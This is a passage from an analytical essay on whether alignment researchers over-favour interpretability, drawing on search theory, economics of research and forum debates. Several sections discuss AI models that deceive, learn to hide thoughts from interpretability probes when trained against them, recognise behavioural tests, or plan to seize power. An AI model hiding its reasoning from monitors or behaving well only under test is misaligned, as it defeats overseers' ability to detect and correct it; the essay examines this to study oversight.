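History may explain part of interpretability's popularity. One commenter credited its early growth to Distill, an online journal whose articles on neural networks had unusually clear text and interactive diagrams. Readers could discover the subject there before hearing any argument about AI risk. Meanwhile, theoretical alignment work lost its main sponsor, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had pioneered it. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* recalled that MIRI more or less declared defeat. Many people concluded that any such approach was doomed. That could have increased interpretability's share of the field even if the work had become no easier or more attractive.

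The most charitable explanation is that researchers believe interpretability is important, and some of their decisions support this. Redwood Research and Conjecture had partly moved away from interpretability by 2023, and Google DeepMind's team later gave up ambitious reverse engineering. All three could have kept producing results, so people who cared only about ease would have had little reason to change. However, these were decisions by a few research leaders, so they are weak evidence of how a student chooses a first project.

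Each explanation leads us to expect something different:

| Why people choose interpretability | What we should find |
|---|---|
| They can make progress quickly | They still choose it when they have years of secure funding and need not report results |
| Outsiders can see that the work is good | They choose it less under those conditions |
| It helps their careers | People with permanent posts choose it less, and many who leave go into commercial engineering |
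| They already like machine learning | The preference shrinks when we compare people with the same background |
| Distill introduced them to it | They knew the articles before they knew about alignment |
| They think it matters most | They ranked it highest before choosing, and leave if it stops looking useful |

A survey of current researchers would not establish why they chose interpretability, because people who have spent three years on a subject tend to think well of it, whatever first drew them in. It would be better to ask applicants to training programmes, before they choose a project, what they have studied, which problems they think matter most and which they hope to work on. The critique would gain support from applicants who rank eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) first but ask to work on interpretability, and lose support from those who rank interpretability first and ask to work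 on it. A critic could still say that the second group learned their ranking from a community that streetlighting had already shaped.

Programmes could then follow everyone who applied, including the people they turned away, and ask those who left why they did. They could also replace the invented 30 and 80 per cent with real retention rates. Ease would look like a better explanation than value if most people who left the hard problems still thought them the most important. The opposite would be true if most had decided that the problems were unimportant or confused.

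Without any of this evidence, the critics' claim about motives is plausible but unproven. It is most convincing for newcomers choosing between interpretability and theory, because nearly every commenter who described that choice mentioned clean projects or quick feedback. Commercial usefulness is the weakest of the proposed causes, because companies could have spent their money on more useful things.

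### Physicists in a separate community

Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people who can see how to begin on the hard problems. He reasons that they will not flinch from those problems, and that they will have progress to show, so selection will not remove them. In his experience, physicists often have this ability. He blames the shortage of such people on student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, because the clubs recruit ordinary science and engineering undergraduates who are not skilled enough. He would look for people at roughly the level of a physics postdoc, with or without the degree; he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He would also have them form a community mostly separate from the present field, so that the people around them reward work on the core problems. His model for this is ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory.

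When a commenter questioned whether hard alignment problems require that kind of intelligence, Wentworth explained that he mainly meant knowledge. Physicists have learned a lot of applied mathematics, and people usually start making progress on a hard alignment problem by noticing that it resembles something they know and borrowing the tools that worked there. He added that someone who stayed motivated could in principle gain most of this knowledge through private study.

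The selection model gives the proposal some support. If the new recruits raised the yearly retention rate on the hard problem from 30 to 60 per cent, about 11 of the original 50 researchers, rather than about one, would remain after three years. Interpretability's share would be 70 per cent instead of 95.

Wentworth's own argument about Bob shows that researchers can stay in a field without making progress. Bob stayed because he had tangible results and felt that he was getting somewhere. A physicist can prove theorems about a simplified agent for years and feel the same. Wentworth says that many people at ILIAD were doing work and making progress, but he rejected that kind of evidence in Bob's case. He also asks whether a piece of work will still be relevant once people have solved the rest of the problem. Answering that requires predicting what the rest of the solution will look like, and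 physicists have no obvious advantage in that.

ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, is also a misleading sample, because the people who attend have already found something in the subject that they can work on. Physicists who looked at the same problems and couldn't see where to start would not have come, so the conference can't show how often physicists find a way to start.

A separate community would have both benefits and costs. A physics doctoral student who commented on *The Field of AI Alignment* wanted to help but didn't know where to begin. The student's only lead was to apply to MATS, which the student feared would end in streetlight research. A community like the one Wentworth describes would give such people another place to go and stop them from copying the majority. But MIRI was in some ways such a community, and a researcher it had supported thought it suffered from being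 an echo chamber and ignoring earlier work. Another commenter noted that this sort of theory has few reliable checks on whether it is making useful progress. People who can't easily test their ideas have a greater need for outsiders who disagree with them.

Forum members later gave *The Field of AI Alignment* mixed reviews. One reviewer scored it minus four, saying that Wentworth was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of MATS scholars, and that much of what he called streetlighting was a correct preference for tractable problems. The reviewer saw most of the essay as a person who likes physics complaining about other people's taste. Neither the review nor the essay gives figures on MATS scholars, though a claim that the field recruits people of the wrong ability should rest on some. Another reviewer gave the essay plus four and found the flinching model insightful,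 but thought that people with good research taste can do excellent alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the whole problem.

A third reviewer objected to "armchair psychologizing" about opponents' mental failings. Wentworth had expected this objection. In the essay, he apologised for speculating about researchers' thinking and admitted that they would find it unfair, but the apology doesn't make the speculation more reliable. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had helped to organise ILIAD, made the point in the comments by parodying the story of the chief executive. In his version, a physicist turned alignment researcher called John has to choose between careful criticism and provocative dismissal, and picks dismissal, which he can write from his armchair. Anyone can make up a plausible story like this about an opponent, whether or not the opponent is right.

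Parts of the proposal don't depend on knowing researchers' motives. If good work on the hard problems can go years without visible results, short grants will end it no matter who is doing it. A funder could choose some qualified applicants at random, give them three years of support with no demand for early results, and compare what they work on with what applicants on ordinary grants work on. If the two groups chose similar problems, pressure to show results would not be what keeps people away from the hard ones. If the first group moved towards ELK or theory, critics would have their first direct evidence that this pressure is a cause, and the funder would know that this kind of grant can change what people work on.

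## When it is right to work on the tractable problem

The critique's last premise is that some effort should move if ease has drawn it to the wrong place. But easy problems may still be the best ones to work on, because people can solve them. This could be true even if researchers stay on them for quick results, as in Wentworth's selection model, and critics may be right that they do. Whether easy problems are the best choice depends on how much harder the alternatives are and how many people have already tried the easy ones.

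### The rule for a single searcher

Bayesian search theory is the mathematics of looking for a lost object when the searcher can put a probability on each place it might be. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, describes a standard version in which the object is in one of several boxes. Each box has three numbers:

- *p*, the probability that the object is there
- *q*, the chance that one look finds the object if it is there
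- *t*, the time that one look takes

To find the object as quickly as possible on average, the searcher should always look next in the box with the highest value of *pq*/*t*. Lidbetter credits this rule to David Blackwell and, independently, to a 1965 paper by Black. After a failed look, the searcher lowers the probability for that box from *p* to *p*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *pq*) and raises the others in proportion.

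To apply the rule to the drunk and his keys, suppose the keys are under the lamp with probability 0.1 and in the park with probability 0.9. If he searches the right place for an hour, he has a 0.5 chance of finding them under the lamp and a 0.02 chance in the park.

| Search so far | Chance that the keys are under the lamp | Chance of finding them in the next hour, under the lamp | Chance of finding them in the next hour, in the park |
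|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| One hour under the lamp | 5.3% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| Two hours under the lamp | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

He should therefore spend two hours under the lamp and then go to the park. After 19 hours there without success, he should return to the lamp for one more hour, because by then he is more likely to find the keys in an hour under the lamp than in another hour in the park. If he follows the rule, he has a 36 per cent chance of finding the keys within 21 hours, compared with 31 per cent if he spends all 21 hours in the park and less than 10 per cent if he never leaves the lamp.

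With these search rates, it is better to search under the lamp first whenever 0.5*p* is greater than 0.02(1 − *p*), or when the chance *p* that the keys are there exceeds about 3.8 per cent. A critic therefore can't show that someone is looking in the wrong place just by showing that the keys are probably somewhere else. The drunk in the joke is looking in the wrong place because for him *p* is zero.

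The result depends heavily on how much the light helps. If an hour of searching under the lamp had a 0.1 chance of finding the keys instead of 0.5, the threshold would rise from 3.8 to 17 per cent, and he should start in the park.

### What the quantities mean in research

A line of research has some probability *p* of containing something that safety depends on. If it does, a given stretch of work has a probability *q* of finding it. That work takes an amount *t* of time and money. Critics of interpretability mostly argue that its *p* is low, so they are disputing where the important problems are. Defenders can accept a fairly low *p* if *q* is much higher than in other lines of research.

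*q* is easy to overestimate for a field that publishes a lot. A team that explains a new circuit every few months often finds something, but *q* includes only the findings that safety needs.

Searchers also have to judge *q* correctly after a failed search, as the hunt for Air France Flight 447 shows. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. Ships listened for its flight recorders' beacons for 31 days and heard nothing, and sonar searches in August 2009 and spring 2010 also failed. French investigators then asked a team of analysts to map where the wreck was likely to be. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team started with a map of probabilities based on earlier accidents, the drift of recovered bodies and the aircraft's last known position, then lowered the probability at each point according to how likely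 the failed searches were to have found a wreck there. In 2011 a search guided by the new map found the wreck within a week.

The ships had already covered that spot when they listened for the beacons. According to *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), the ships would very probably have heard the beacons if they had been working. Welsh observed in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) that nobody would have found the wreck if the analysts had ruled out the area.

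This error can be large. Suppose an area has a 50 per cent chance of containing a wreck, and a search finds nothing. Searchers who think their method detects 90 per cent of wrecks will lower their estimate to 9 per cent. If the method detects only 30 per cent, the estimate should be 41 per cent.

Alignment researchers can make the same mistake. Those who gave up on theoretical work after MIRI retreated from it were right only if MIRI's methods would probably have found an answer if one existed. Likewise, one tool's disappointing results justify abandoning interpretability only if that tool would probably have found what it was looking for if it was there.

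### What changes with a crowd

People in effective altruism compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability has a narrower meaning here than progress per unit of work: it is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage increase that one more person represents, so it is high when few people work on the problem. The three multiply together:

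good done per extra person = (good done / share solved) × (share solved / % more effort) × (% more effort / extra person)

Tractability times neglectedness gives the progress an extra person makes, which corresponds to *q*/*t* in the search rule. Importance corresponds to *p*, since solving a problem that safety doesn't depend on does little good.

Critics can cite the size of interpretability to argue that other work is more neglected. The September 2025 headcount listed 122 people in interpretability and 8 in agent foundations. One recruit therefore increases effort by 0.8 per cent in interpretability and by 12.5 per cent in agent foundations, about 15 times as much. Interpretability would be the better choice only if its importance multiplied by its tractability were more than 15 times that of agent foundations. But this assumes that, after allowing for tractability, doubling a group of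 8 produces as much progress as doubling a group of 122. If nobody can see how to start on a problem, ten recruits may make as little progress as one.

The search example leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose 21 people look for the keys at the same time, for one hour each. The first person under the lamp adds 5 percentage points to the chance that somebody finds them, and the second adds 2.5. A third would add only 1.25, while the first person in the park adds 1.8. The best arrangement is 2 people under the lamp and 19 in the park, even though anyone searching alone should start under the lamp.

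One reviewer of Wentworth's essay replied that much so-called streetlighting is correct prioritisation. But each researcher's choice can be correct on its own even if the field as a whole divides its effort badly. A newcomer therefore has to know what other people are already working on to decide which problem to choose.

Unlike a search for one set of keys, research can create more work worth doing. Explaining one circuit may reveal three more worth studying, or produce a tool that makes the next one easier to explain. In that case, the hundredth researcher may still have plenty to do, and crowding is a weaker objection than the keys example suggests.

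### Deadlines and false finds

The search rule assumes that every hour in the park is equally promising. But a hard research problem may take years of preparation before anyone has a chance of solving it. Suppose the drunk will find nothing in the park for the first ten hours, while he learns his way around. After that, he has a 10 per cent chance of finding the keys each hour, if they are there. If he applied the rule one hour at a time, he would never start, because the next hour in the park would have no chance of turning up the keys. Yet if he spent 20 hours there, he would have a 59 per cent chance of finding them.

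If powerful AI is close, researchers have reason to favour work that can produce results before it arrives over problems that need a decade of groundwork. That isn't automatically a reason to choose interpretability, because fully understanding a large model may need a decade of groundwork too. Wentworth's own doubts about interpretability were mainly about time.

The rule also assumes that the searcher recognises the object. Suppose that an hour under the lamp has a 5 per cent chance of turning up the drunk's own keys and a 20 per cent chance of turning up a stranger's, which look the same. Four out of five times that he finds keys, they will be the wrong ones, and he will stop searching unless he tries them in his door. Freedman's cardiologists made this kind of mistake when they assumed that a steady heartbeat meant a healthier patient.

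False findings are an objection to measurable research when the measure is poor. They can be an even stronger objection to research on problems that are hard to measure, because its results are harder to check. Researchers should be able to expose a wrong claim about a circuit by intervening on the network. But if a theorist's definition of deception is subtly wrong, there may be no experiment that exposes the error, and other theorists may build on it for years.

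### The nirvana fallacy

Leo Gao accused Wentworth of a "nirvana fallacy", which means rejecting something useful because it falls short of an ideal. In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, he compared critics of mainstream alignment work to the language and vision researchers who had once dismissed neural networks. Those researchers said that the networks learned syntax without meaning, or only matched patterns, so making them bigger would not lead to real intelligence. Gao thought they had a point, since even recent networks had trouble with some basic reasoning, but that they were wrong to conclude that the networks were no progress at all. He added that early progress on a hard problem often doesn't look like an attack on the hardest part.

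Wentworth accepted this to some extent, but he thought that in many cases we can see from what people are doing that it will not help with the hard problem, even indirectly. Another commenter shared the worries of Wentworth and like-minded critics, but doubted that they had looked closely enough. The commenter complained that these critics repeated one general objection, often apparently without reading the papers, when they could have shown researchers where a particular project would fail.

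Gao's comparison shows that experts can be confident that a line of work has a very low *p* and be wrong, but not that they usually are. He chose a case in which the dismissed research succeeded, and someone could as easily choose a popular programme whose critics rightly expected it to fail. His own case is also open to dispute. A third commenter doubted that the sceptical linguists had changed their minds, and mentioned a recent paper arguing that what language models do is engineering, with no understanding of language behind it.

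### Building a streetlight

Researchers can also make more problems tractable. In another forum discussion, a critic complained that interpretability researchers look inside models for things people already understand, and put off the question of how to recognise a new way of thinking. One commenter replied that no topic is under a streetlight until somebody builds one. The commenter guessed that only 100 to 1,000 people worldwide work on interpretability professionally, so a question may be unstudied simply because nobody has got to it yet.

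The commenter asked what an experiment on the neglected problem might look like, and the critic sketched one. A system gambles and predicts simple physical events all day but has no explicit grasp of probability. An interpreter who can see only some of its internals has to notice that probabilistic reasoning is spreading through the system before the system makes it explicit. The critic called this the easy version because the interpreter already understands probability, but still preferred theory. The commenter wanted to see the research done but thought it was too large for a pilot project.

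Building a light can greatly improve the drunk's chance of finding his keys. Suppose that, after his two hours under the lamp, he spends five of his 19 hours in the park putting up a light that raises his hourly chance there from 0.02 to 0.2. His total chance of finding the keys rises from 36 to 94 per cent. The attempt is worthwhile even if it has only a little more than a 10 per cent chance of working. But someone who compared only the chances of finding the keys in the next hour would never build the light, because the drunk can't search while he is building it.

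Many defenders of interpretability would say that explaining small models develops tools that will later make deception in large ones visible. The critic in the forum discussion agreed that easy work can build knowledge and tools, but thought that leaving the hard problems for later is "what streetlighting looks like". The critic wanted researchers to move on to harder problems quickly, and thought that they were not doing so. A defender can answer by naming the hard problem that a tool is meant to help solve, and the result that would show it had begun to help. Without that, neither side can tell whether the work is progress towards the hard problem or just more work on easy ones.

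### Gems and genes

In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (2024), economists Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues test whether partial information can lead a whole group to search in the wrong place. In their model, this can happen without anyone using bad judgement. In one example, five people choose among five projects over two rounds. Each project is worth 0 with probability 0.7, 6 with probability 0.1 and 15 with probability 0.2. After the first round, everyone sees what the chosen projects were worth. People who choose the same project each receive its full value.

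If nobody knows anything at the start, the five people try all five projects and then take the best. Each earns 14.6 on average, and the group finds a project worth 15 about two-thirds of the time. If everyone instead learns at the start that one project is worth 6, an untried project is worth only 3.6 on average. A person who explores then gives up 2.4 in the first round, while the chance of finding something better adds only 1.8 in the second. Everyone therefore takes the known project twice and earns 12, and nobody finds a project worth 15.

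Each person here chooses sensibly, but the group does worse because one person bears the burden of exploring and all five share what she learns. If the chance that a project is worth 15 falls from 0.2 to 0.1, however, and the chance that it is worth nothing rises to match, exploring brings each person only 9.8, and the group is right to stay with the known project, which is worth 6.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tried the game on 180 people in Vienna in December 2024. Groups of five looked for gems hidden in five mountains. A mountain held a topaz with probability 60 per cent, a ruby with 20 per cent and a diamond with 20 per cent. A topaz might be worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. In some of the 720 rounds the players saw one mountain's gem before they started. Compared with seeing nothing, seeing a ruby had three effects:

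- Groups explored less, by 38.6 percentage points of the mountains they had not been shown.
- They became 56 per cent less likely to find a diamond, in rounds that had one.
- Their earnings fell by about 5 per cent.

Seeing a topaz made no clear difference. The gap between the last two effects matters for alignment. Players who missed the diamond lost little because they still had their rubies. Alignment researchers are in a similar position if moderately useful safety research adds up to moderate safety, but if safety requires a breakthrough, the 56 per cent is the better guide to what they lose.

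The effect was weaker when players competed for payoffs. When a mountain paid only the first three players to reach it, the ruby no longer reduced earnings, though groups still explored less. When it paid only the first player, the ruby had no significant effect. Crowding in a research field may therefore partly correct itself, if latecomers get less credit and move to other problems. Funders who keep paying for more studies of the same kind would weaken that correction.

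The same economists looked for the pattern in real research on the genes behind human diseases. Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of "good" cholesterol, had a moderately promising gene by 1982. Scientists concentrated on it and did not find the gene that causes the disease until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disease of the colon, turned up only weak leads, so scientists searched more widely and found the cause in 1991. The two diseases had a similar number of publications.

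To see whether this was typical, Hoelzemann and colleagues compared diseases by the best genetic lead scientists had found by 2000. In their main comparison of 5,519 diseases, those with a moderately promising lead were 11 percentage points less likely to see a breakthrough than those with only weak leads, and breakthroughs took 1.7 years longer. Their introduction gives a count of 3,864 diseases and larger effects of 16 points and 2.8 years. The size of the effect is uncertain, and the working paper has not been peer-reviewed.

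The delay remained when the economists looked only at diseases that eventually had a breakthrough, so it does not seem to be only because some diseases have no better gene to find. Scientists also tend to study a gene earlier if mice have a version of it, since experiments on mice are cheaper. The economists found that diseases whose mouse-testable genes happened to include many moderate leads had fewer and later breakthroughs. This makes it more likely that the early leads caused the delay.

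In genetics more generally, scientists tend to pay more attention to genes that are easier to study. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) found in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* that a small set of chemical, physical and biological properties explains much of the variation in how heavily scientists study different genes. With information about related genes in laboratory animals, they could predict how many papers a human gene had, when the first was published and how much funding the gene received from the US National Institutes of Health.

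This does not show that the ignored genes matter, but other work suggests that some do. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* explains that little-studied genes often turn up as hits in experiments that test thousands of genes at once, but that scientists then drop them when they write up the results. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports that researchers passed over genes that large experiments had linked to the disease if those genes were not already well studied. The paper acknowledges that it was not yet possible to tell how important any individual gene was.

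Geneticists can run a broad, cheap experiment that flags a gene nobody has studied, which gives them some evidence of what their field has overlooked. Alignment researchers have no equivalent screen to rank neglected problems by how much safety depends on them. The evidence from genetics makes it plausible that able researchers will concentrate on a decent lead, but it doesn't show whether interpretability is such a lead, or whether there is a better one to find.

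### If machines take over the measurable work

The case for tractable work also depends on who else can do it. In May 2026, someone moving into AI safety wondered in a forum post, *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, which fields AI systems would soon take over. Three months later, researchers at Anthropic reported evidence on one kind of work.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults in smaller models, including flattery, deception and compliance with harmful requests. Five worked on each fault in parallel. Each one read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw the resulting scores on several benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For all ten faults,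 the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen.

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The automated researchers beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the automated researchers, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people were paid $150. Starting from a human idea did not improve the automated researchers' results.

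In the search example, this is like sending a cheap robot to look under the lamp. If the robot searches as well as a person and finds nothing in five hours, the chance that the keys are there falls from 10 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. That is far below the 3.8 per cent threshold, so a person who arrives afterwards should go straight to the park. If the robot finds the keys, nobody else needs to search.

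None of the ten tasks involved interpretability research, so the study doesn't show that machines can do it. But the tasks suited machines because of the same features that defenders praise, such as clear problems and measurable results. An interpretability project with a good automatic score may soon need few people. Projects in which someone has to judge whether an explanation is complete or answers the right question will probably need people for longer.

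Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn about automating that second kind of work. They argue that alignment includes important tasks with no clear standard of success, many of which people find hard to supervise. Even an AI system that isn't trying to deceive anyone could produce convincing research that contains a critical error, leaving its developers confident that the next system is safe when it isn't. Such errors are most likely on the tasks where research is hardest to check.

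Automated researchers may also search quickly without searching widely, although people can instruct them to look for new methods. Chen and colleagues found that 98 per cent of the methods for reducing flattery were variations on one approach, in which the model learns from its own better answers, and that 95 per cent of those for power seeking used another standard technique. In both cases the machines were following the dominant literature. When Chen and colleagues ran versions that accepted only novel methods, the winning method did much better in a separate behavioural test for power seeking but worse in one for flattery.

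This leaves people with the job of making problems measurable. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks while machines look for methods that improve the scores. They note that the machines have nothing to work towards without a benchmark, as with faults that nobody has noticed yet. The forum post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* tentatively forecasts that most research on AI capabilities will speed up tenfold before safety research does, mainly because capabilities research gets clearer feedback. It recommends that safety researchers respond by building benchmarks and writing research proposals that AI systems can work on.

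A benchmark for a poorly understood problem is hard to build because someone first has to decide what success would look like. For eliciting latent knowledge, that means finding a way to score a model's honesty about things that people can't check. A researcher might spend years on this with nothing to show, and her work would look much like the theory that newcomers now avoid. But if she succeeded, thousands of automated researchers could start on the problem immediately.

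## Whether the most important alignment problems lie elsewhere

The critique's third premise is that the most important alignment problems lie elsewhere, so that *p* in the search rule is low for interpretability. Critics support this premise with four different arguments: the hard part of alignment does not show up in current models, some other method always works better, large networks are too complex to explain, and anything less than a nearly complete explanation is useless.

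### A problem that today's models don't show

In July 2022 Nate Soares, of MIRI, reviewed about a dozen research plans and argued that most of them missed the "hard bits" of alignment. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will quickly extend to many new areas, but the good behaviour it learned in training will not. He calls this the sharp left turn and compares it to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but humans gained many of their abilities through culture rather than genes, and they used those abilities to invent birth control.

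In an earlier post, *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares says that keeping such a system aimed at anything at all looks harder to him than deciding where to aim it. He thinks nobody knows how to build even a system that reliably turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond, which is just carbon atoms in a particular lattice. Truth is much harder to define. He therefore thinks that a plan that begins by making an AI system truthful assumes the harder problem is already solved.

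He expects tools for reading a model's internals to run into the same trouble. He imagines people who scan animals' brains throughout the course of evolution. They decode the visual cortex and keep up as far as the primates. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the scanners can no longer make sense of what it is thinking. According to Soares, interpretability would solve the hard part only under three conditions:

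- The tools still work on difficult concepts after the sharp left turn.
- The system's design makes it easy to aim at a concept of the developers' choosing.
- The tools give developers such a deep understanding of the system that they can do the aiming.

He doubts all three but gives no numbers. If each had a one in three chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold would be about 4 per cent.

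Soares is at most a partial ally of interpretability's critics, however. He complains that most newcomers to alignment work on things with little bearing on the hard part, but he explicitly exempts interpretability, which he wants to see grow. He objects that its researchers aim too low, at targets they could hit without being able to reshape a dangerous system. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, calls understanding AI systems the field's big bottleneck. Soares also credits John Wentworth with attacking the real problem, because Wentworth hopes to find a common format for concepts that would let people identify an AI system's concepts even as its thinking changes. Soares doubts that this will work. But how a system's concepts map onto ours is a question about its internals, so at least some of the hard part is within the subject interpretability researchers study.

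Knowing why a method works also helps to predict when it will fail. If a developer knows only that a training method makes a model honest in every test, she can only guess whether it will work on a much more capable model. If she finds that it works by linking what the model says to an internal signal for what is true, she can ask what would break that link. For example, a more capable model might also have a signal for what its overseers believe, and training might have linked its answers to that signal instead. She can check the next model for this before relying on it, though she may not have time if the sharp left turn is as sudden as Soares fears.

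Evidence that would settle how sudden the change will be is hard to find. Soares says his view does not predict much more warning than we already have, so years of well-behaved models would not count strongly against it. He has no experiment to offer people who doubt the sharp left turn, and they have little reason to accept his ranking of research.

### Hidden thoughts and alien concepts

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) quotes three objections to interpretability itself from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI. The first is that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". If developers train a model until their interpretability tool stops detecting bad thoughts, the model may learn to hide those thoughts from the tool.

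Suppose that 20 of 100 trained models are deceptive and a probe detects 16 of them. A developer who discards those 16 has 84 models left, of which 4, or about 5 per cent, are deceptive. Another developer keeps all 100 and trains the 16 until the probe no longer responds to them. If half of the 16 become honest and half learn to deceive in a way the probe misses, 12 of the 100 models are still deceptive, and the probe detects none of them.

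This is a good reason to keep some tools out of training, as teachers keep exam questions out of lessons, but not to stop using the tools altogether. Rohin Shah, who works at Google DeepMind, replied to Segerie that the same objection applies to any technique for building aligned models. For example, training a model until it passes behavioural tests may produce one that has only learned to pass them.

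Yudkowsky's second objection is that an AI system does not think as people do, so there may be no explanation of its thinking that a person could follow. The best evidence against this comes from chess. In 2023 Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar ideas from the internals of AlphaZero, a chess program far stronger than any human, and taught them to skilled players, who found them useful. Segerie was impressed but thought the work was closer to a detailed study of the program's behaviour, guided by its internals. Chess is also a favourable case because the players already understood the rules and the aim of the game. A system that reasons about things nobody has thought of may be much harder to follow.

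The third objection is that an AI system's outputs take effect through a world that nobody fully understands, so people cannot tell from the outputs whether the results will be good. Segerie adds that part of a system's thinking may happen outside the network. If a model looks up a recipe and follows it, the danger may be in the recipe. He also quotes the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who argues that a model that would seize power may not yet have a plan to do so. Similarly, a robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle, but it would do something if it were put in one. Researchers who search such a model for a plan will not find one, because the model has not made it yet. These cases mainly affect attempts to rule out a fault, and a researcher who finds a plan to deceive people has still learned something important.

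### A better method for every purpose

Segerie had steered many students into interpretability before he changed his mind about it. His post goes through a list, compiled by Neel Nanda, of twenty theories of impact, which are chains of steps from a piece of research to a safer outcome. His main objection is that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. For example:

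| Purpose | What Segerie would do instead |
|---|---|
| Predict what future AI systems will be able to do | Read the latest conference papers |
| Find out whether a model is deceptive | Prompt it in different ways and read its written reasoning |
| Make models right for the right reasons | Train them on each step of their reasoning |
| Help rival developers to trust each other | Work on governance and speak to experts |
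| Give companies and regulators a safety standard | Test models for dangerous abilities |

Segerie later reviewed his post and graded each claim. He still thought this objection was basically right, but gave it only a middling grade. He could not name a mechanistic technique that did better than ordinary methods at a practical goal on a realistic task. He thought his claim that finding deception with interpretability was "out of reach" had become a little too strong, and now preferred to say that finding it without interpretability was much simpler. He also thought he had been wrong to fear that useful interpretability research would be too dangerous to publish, and that he had undervalued understanding models better.

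A method can be worse than its rivals and still be worth using alongside them. Suppose behavioural tests catch 80 out of 100 deceptive models, while interpretability tools catch only 40. The value of adding the tools depends on how many of the 20 models that the tests miss are caught by the tools, which could be anywhere from none to all. If the two methods fail independently, the tools catch 8 of the 20, and the total rises to 88. Segerie's comparison doesn't show whether the two methods fail on different models, but there is some reason to hope they do, because behavioural tests miss models that recognise the tests and behave well in them.

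The alternatives may also be worse than they look. In the discussion of Segerie's post, a commenter, evidently Hubinger, complained that Segerie had quoted him on how hard it is to detect deception with interpretability but left out his view that other methods are harder still. A model can deceive without writing out its deception in a form people can read, and developers can show that deception exists without learning how to discourage it.

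Detecting a fault, by whatever method, is also of limited use if the developer can't fix it. In his post, Segerie cites Shah's observation that a developer who finds a fatal fault can shelve the model, but a less careful company may then release a similar one. He also cites Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, who pointed out that a second model will probably have the same fault unless the developer understands what went wrong. Steiner's point makes tools that only detect faults less valuable, but it is a reason to want research that explains what causes them.

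Shah suspected that Segerie was really objecting to more than interpretability, and that his arguments counted against most attempts to build aligned AI. Segerie agreed that he thought most alignment work was less important than governance. He believes that enough coordination would keep humanity safe, but that no amount of interpretability would. Atomic bombs, for example, are still dangerous even though people understand them very well.

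Soares takes nearly the opposite view of coordination. He doubts that governments can achieve enough of it, though he is glad when people try, and he thinks officials could not tell real technical solutions from bad ones. Soares and Segerie could both be right that most current research misses the main problem, but they disagree about what to work on instead. Someone who left interpretability on Segerie's advice would go into governance, which Soares expects to fail without a technical solution.

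### Uses that nobody can list in advance

In a comment on Segerie's post, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo argued that checking each proposed use is the wrong way to judge new science, because nobody can imagine what a breakthrough will make possible until it happens. Nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo called interpretability the clear best bet for a principled understanding of how neural networks learn, and thought this was enough to recommend it. He said alignment researchers too often reason backwards from the outcome they want instead of following the questions on which they can learn something.

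Segerie replied that "this proves too much". He has a point, because a knot theorist, or anyone else who works from curiosity, could also say that nobody can foresee the uses of their work. Ngo also picked examples that had succeeded, as Gao did with neural networks. The uses of agent foundations are at least as hard to foresee as those of interpretability, so the argument from unforeseeable uses gives a researcher no reason to prefer one to the other.

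To choose among problems, Ngo would look for deep ones with surprising phenomena and quick feedback from reality. These criteria favour interpretability over most theory. Quick feedback lets researchers find out that they are wrong, which matters more when nobody knows what the right answer looks like, though critics will say it is also just what draws people to the streetlight. Depth is harder to judge, because people who enjoy a problem usually think it is deep.

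Researchers found that a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello had built an internal picture of the board, which is some evidence that interpretability meets this condition. One commenter in the same discussion called this kind of match between a network's internals and the source of its data the most striking result in interpretability, and said most current theories of deep learning would not have predicted it. Another thought that anyone who wants a theory of deep learning should work on one directly and use interpretability to investigate where the theory fails. For example, if a theory explained 80 per cent of a model's behaviour, interpretability researchers could study the other 20.

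Even if Ngo is right, the benefits may come too late. Volta built the first battery in 1800, and Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. Someone who expects powerful AI within ten years needs a reason to think interpretability will become useful much faster than that. Shah's version of the argument is easier to test because he names some uses. He hopes researchers will learn to check automatically which topics a model's reasoning involves, so that AI systems in a debate can criticise each other's hidden reasoning as well as their stated arguments. He also hopes researchers will be able to find out whether a model caused a serious accident through deception, a badly specified goal or simple ignorance. If several more years of work bring neither use any closer, that will be evidence against his argument.

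Ngo did agree with Segerie that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight, judging by the figures on junior researchers' projects.

### Too complex to explain

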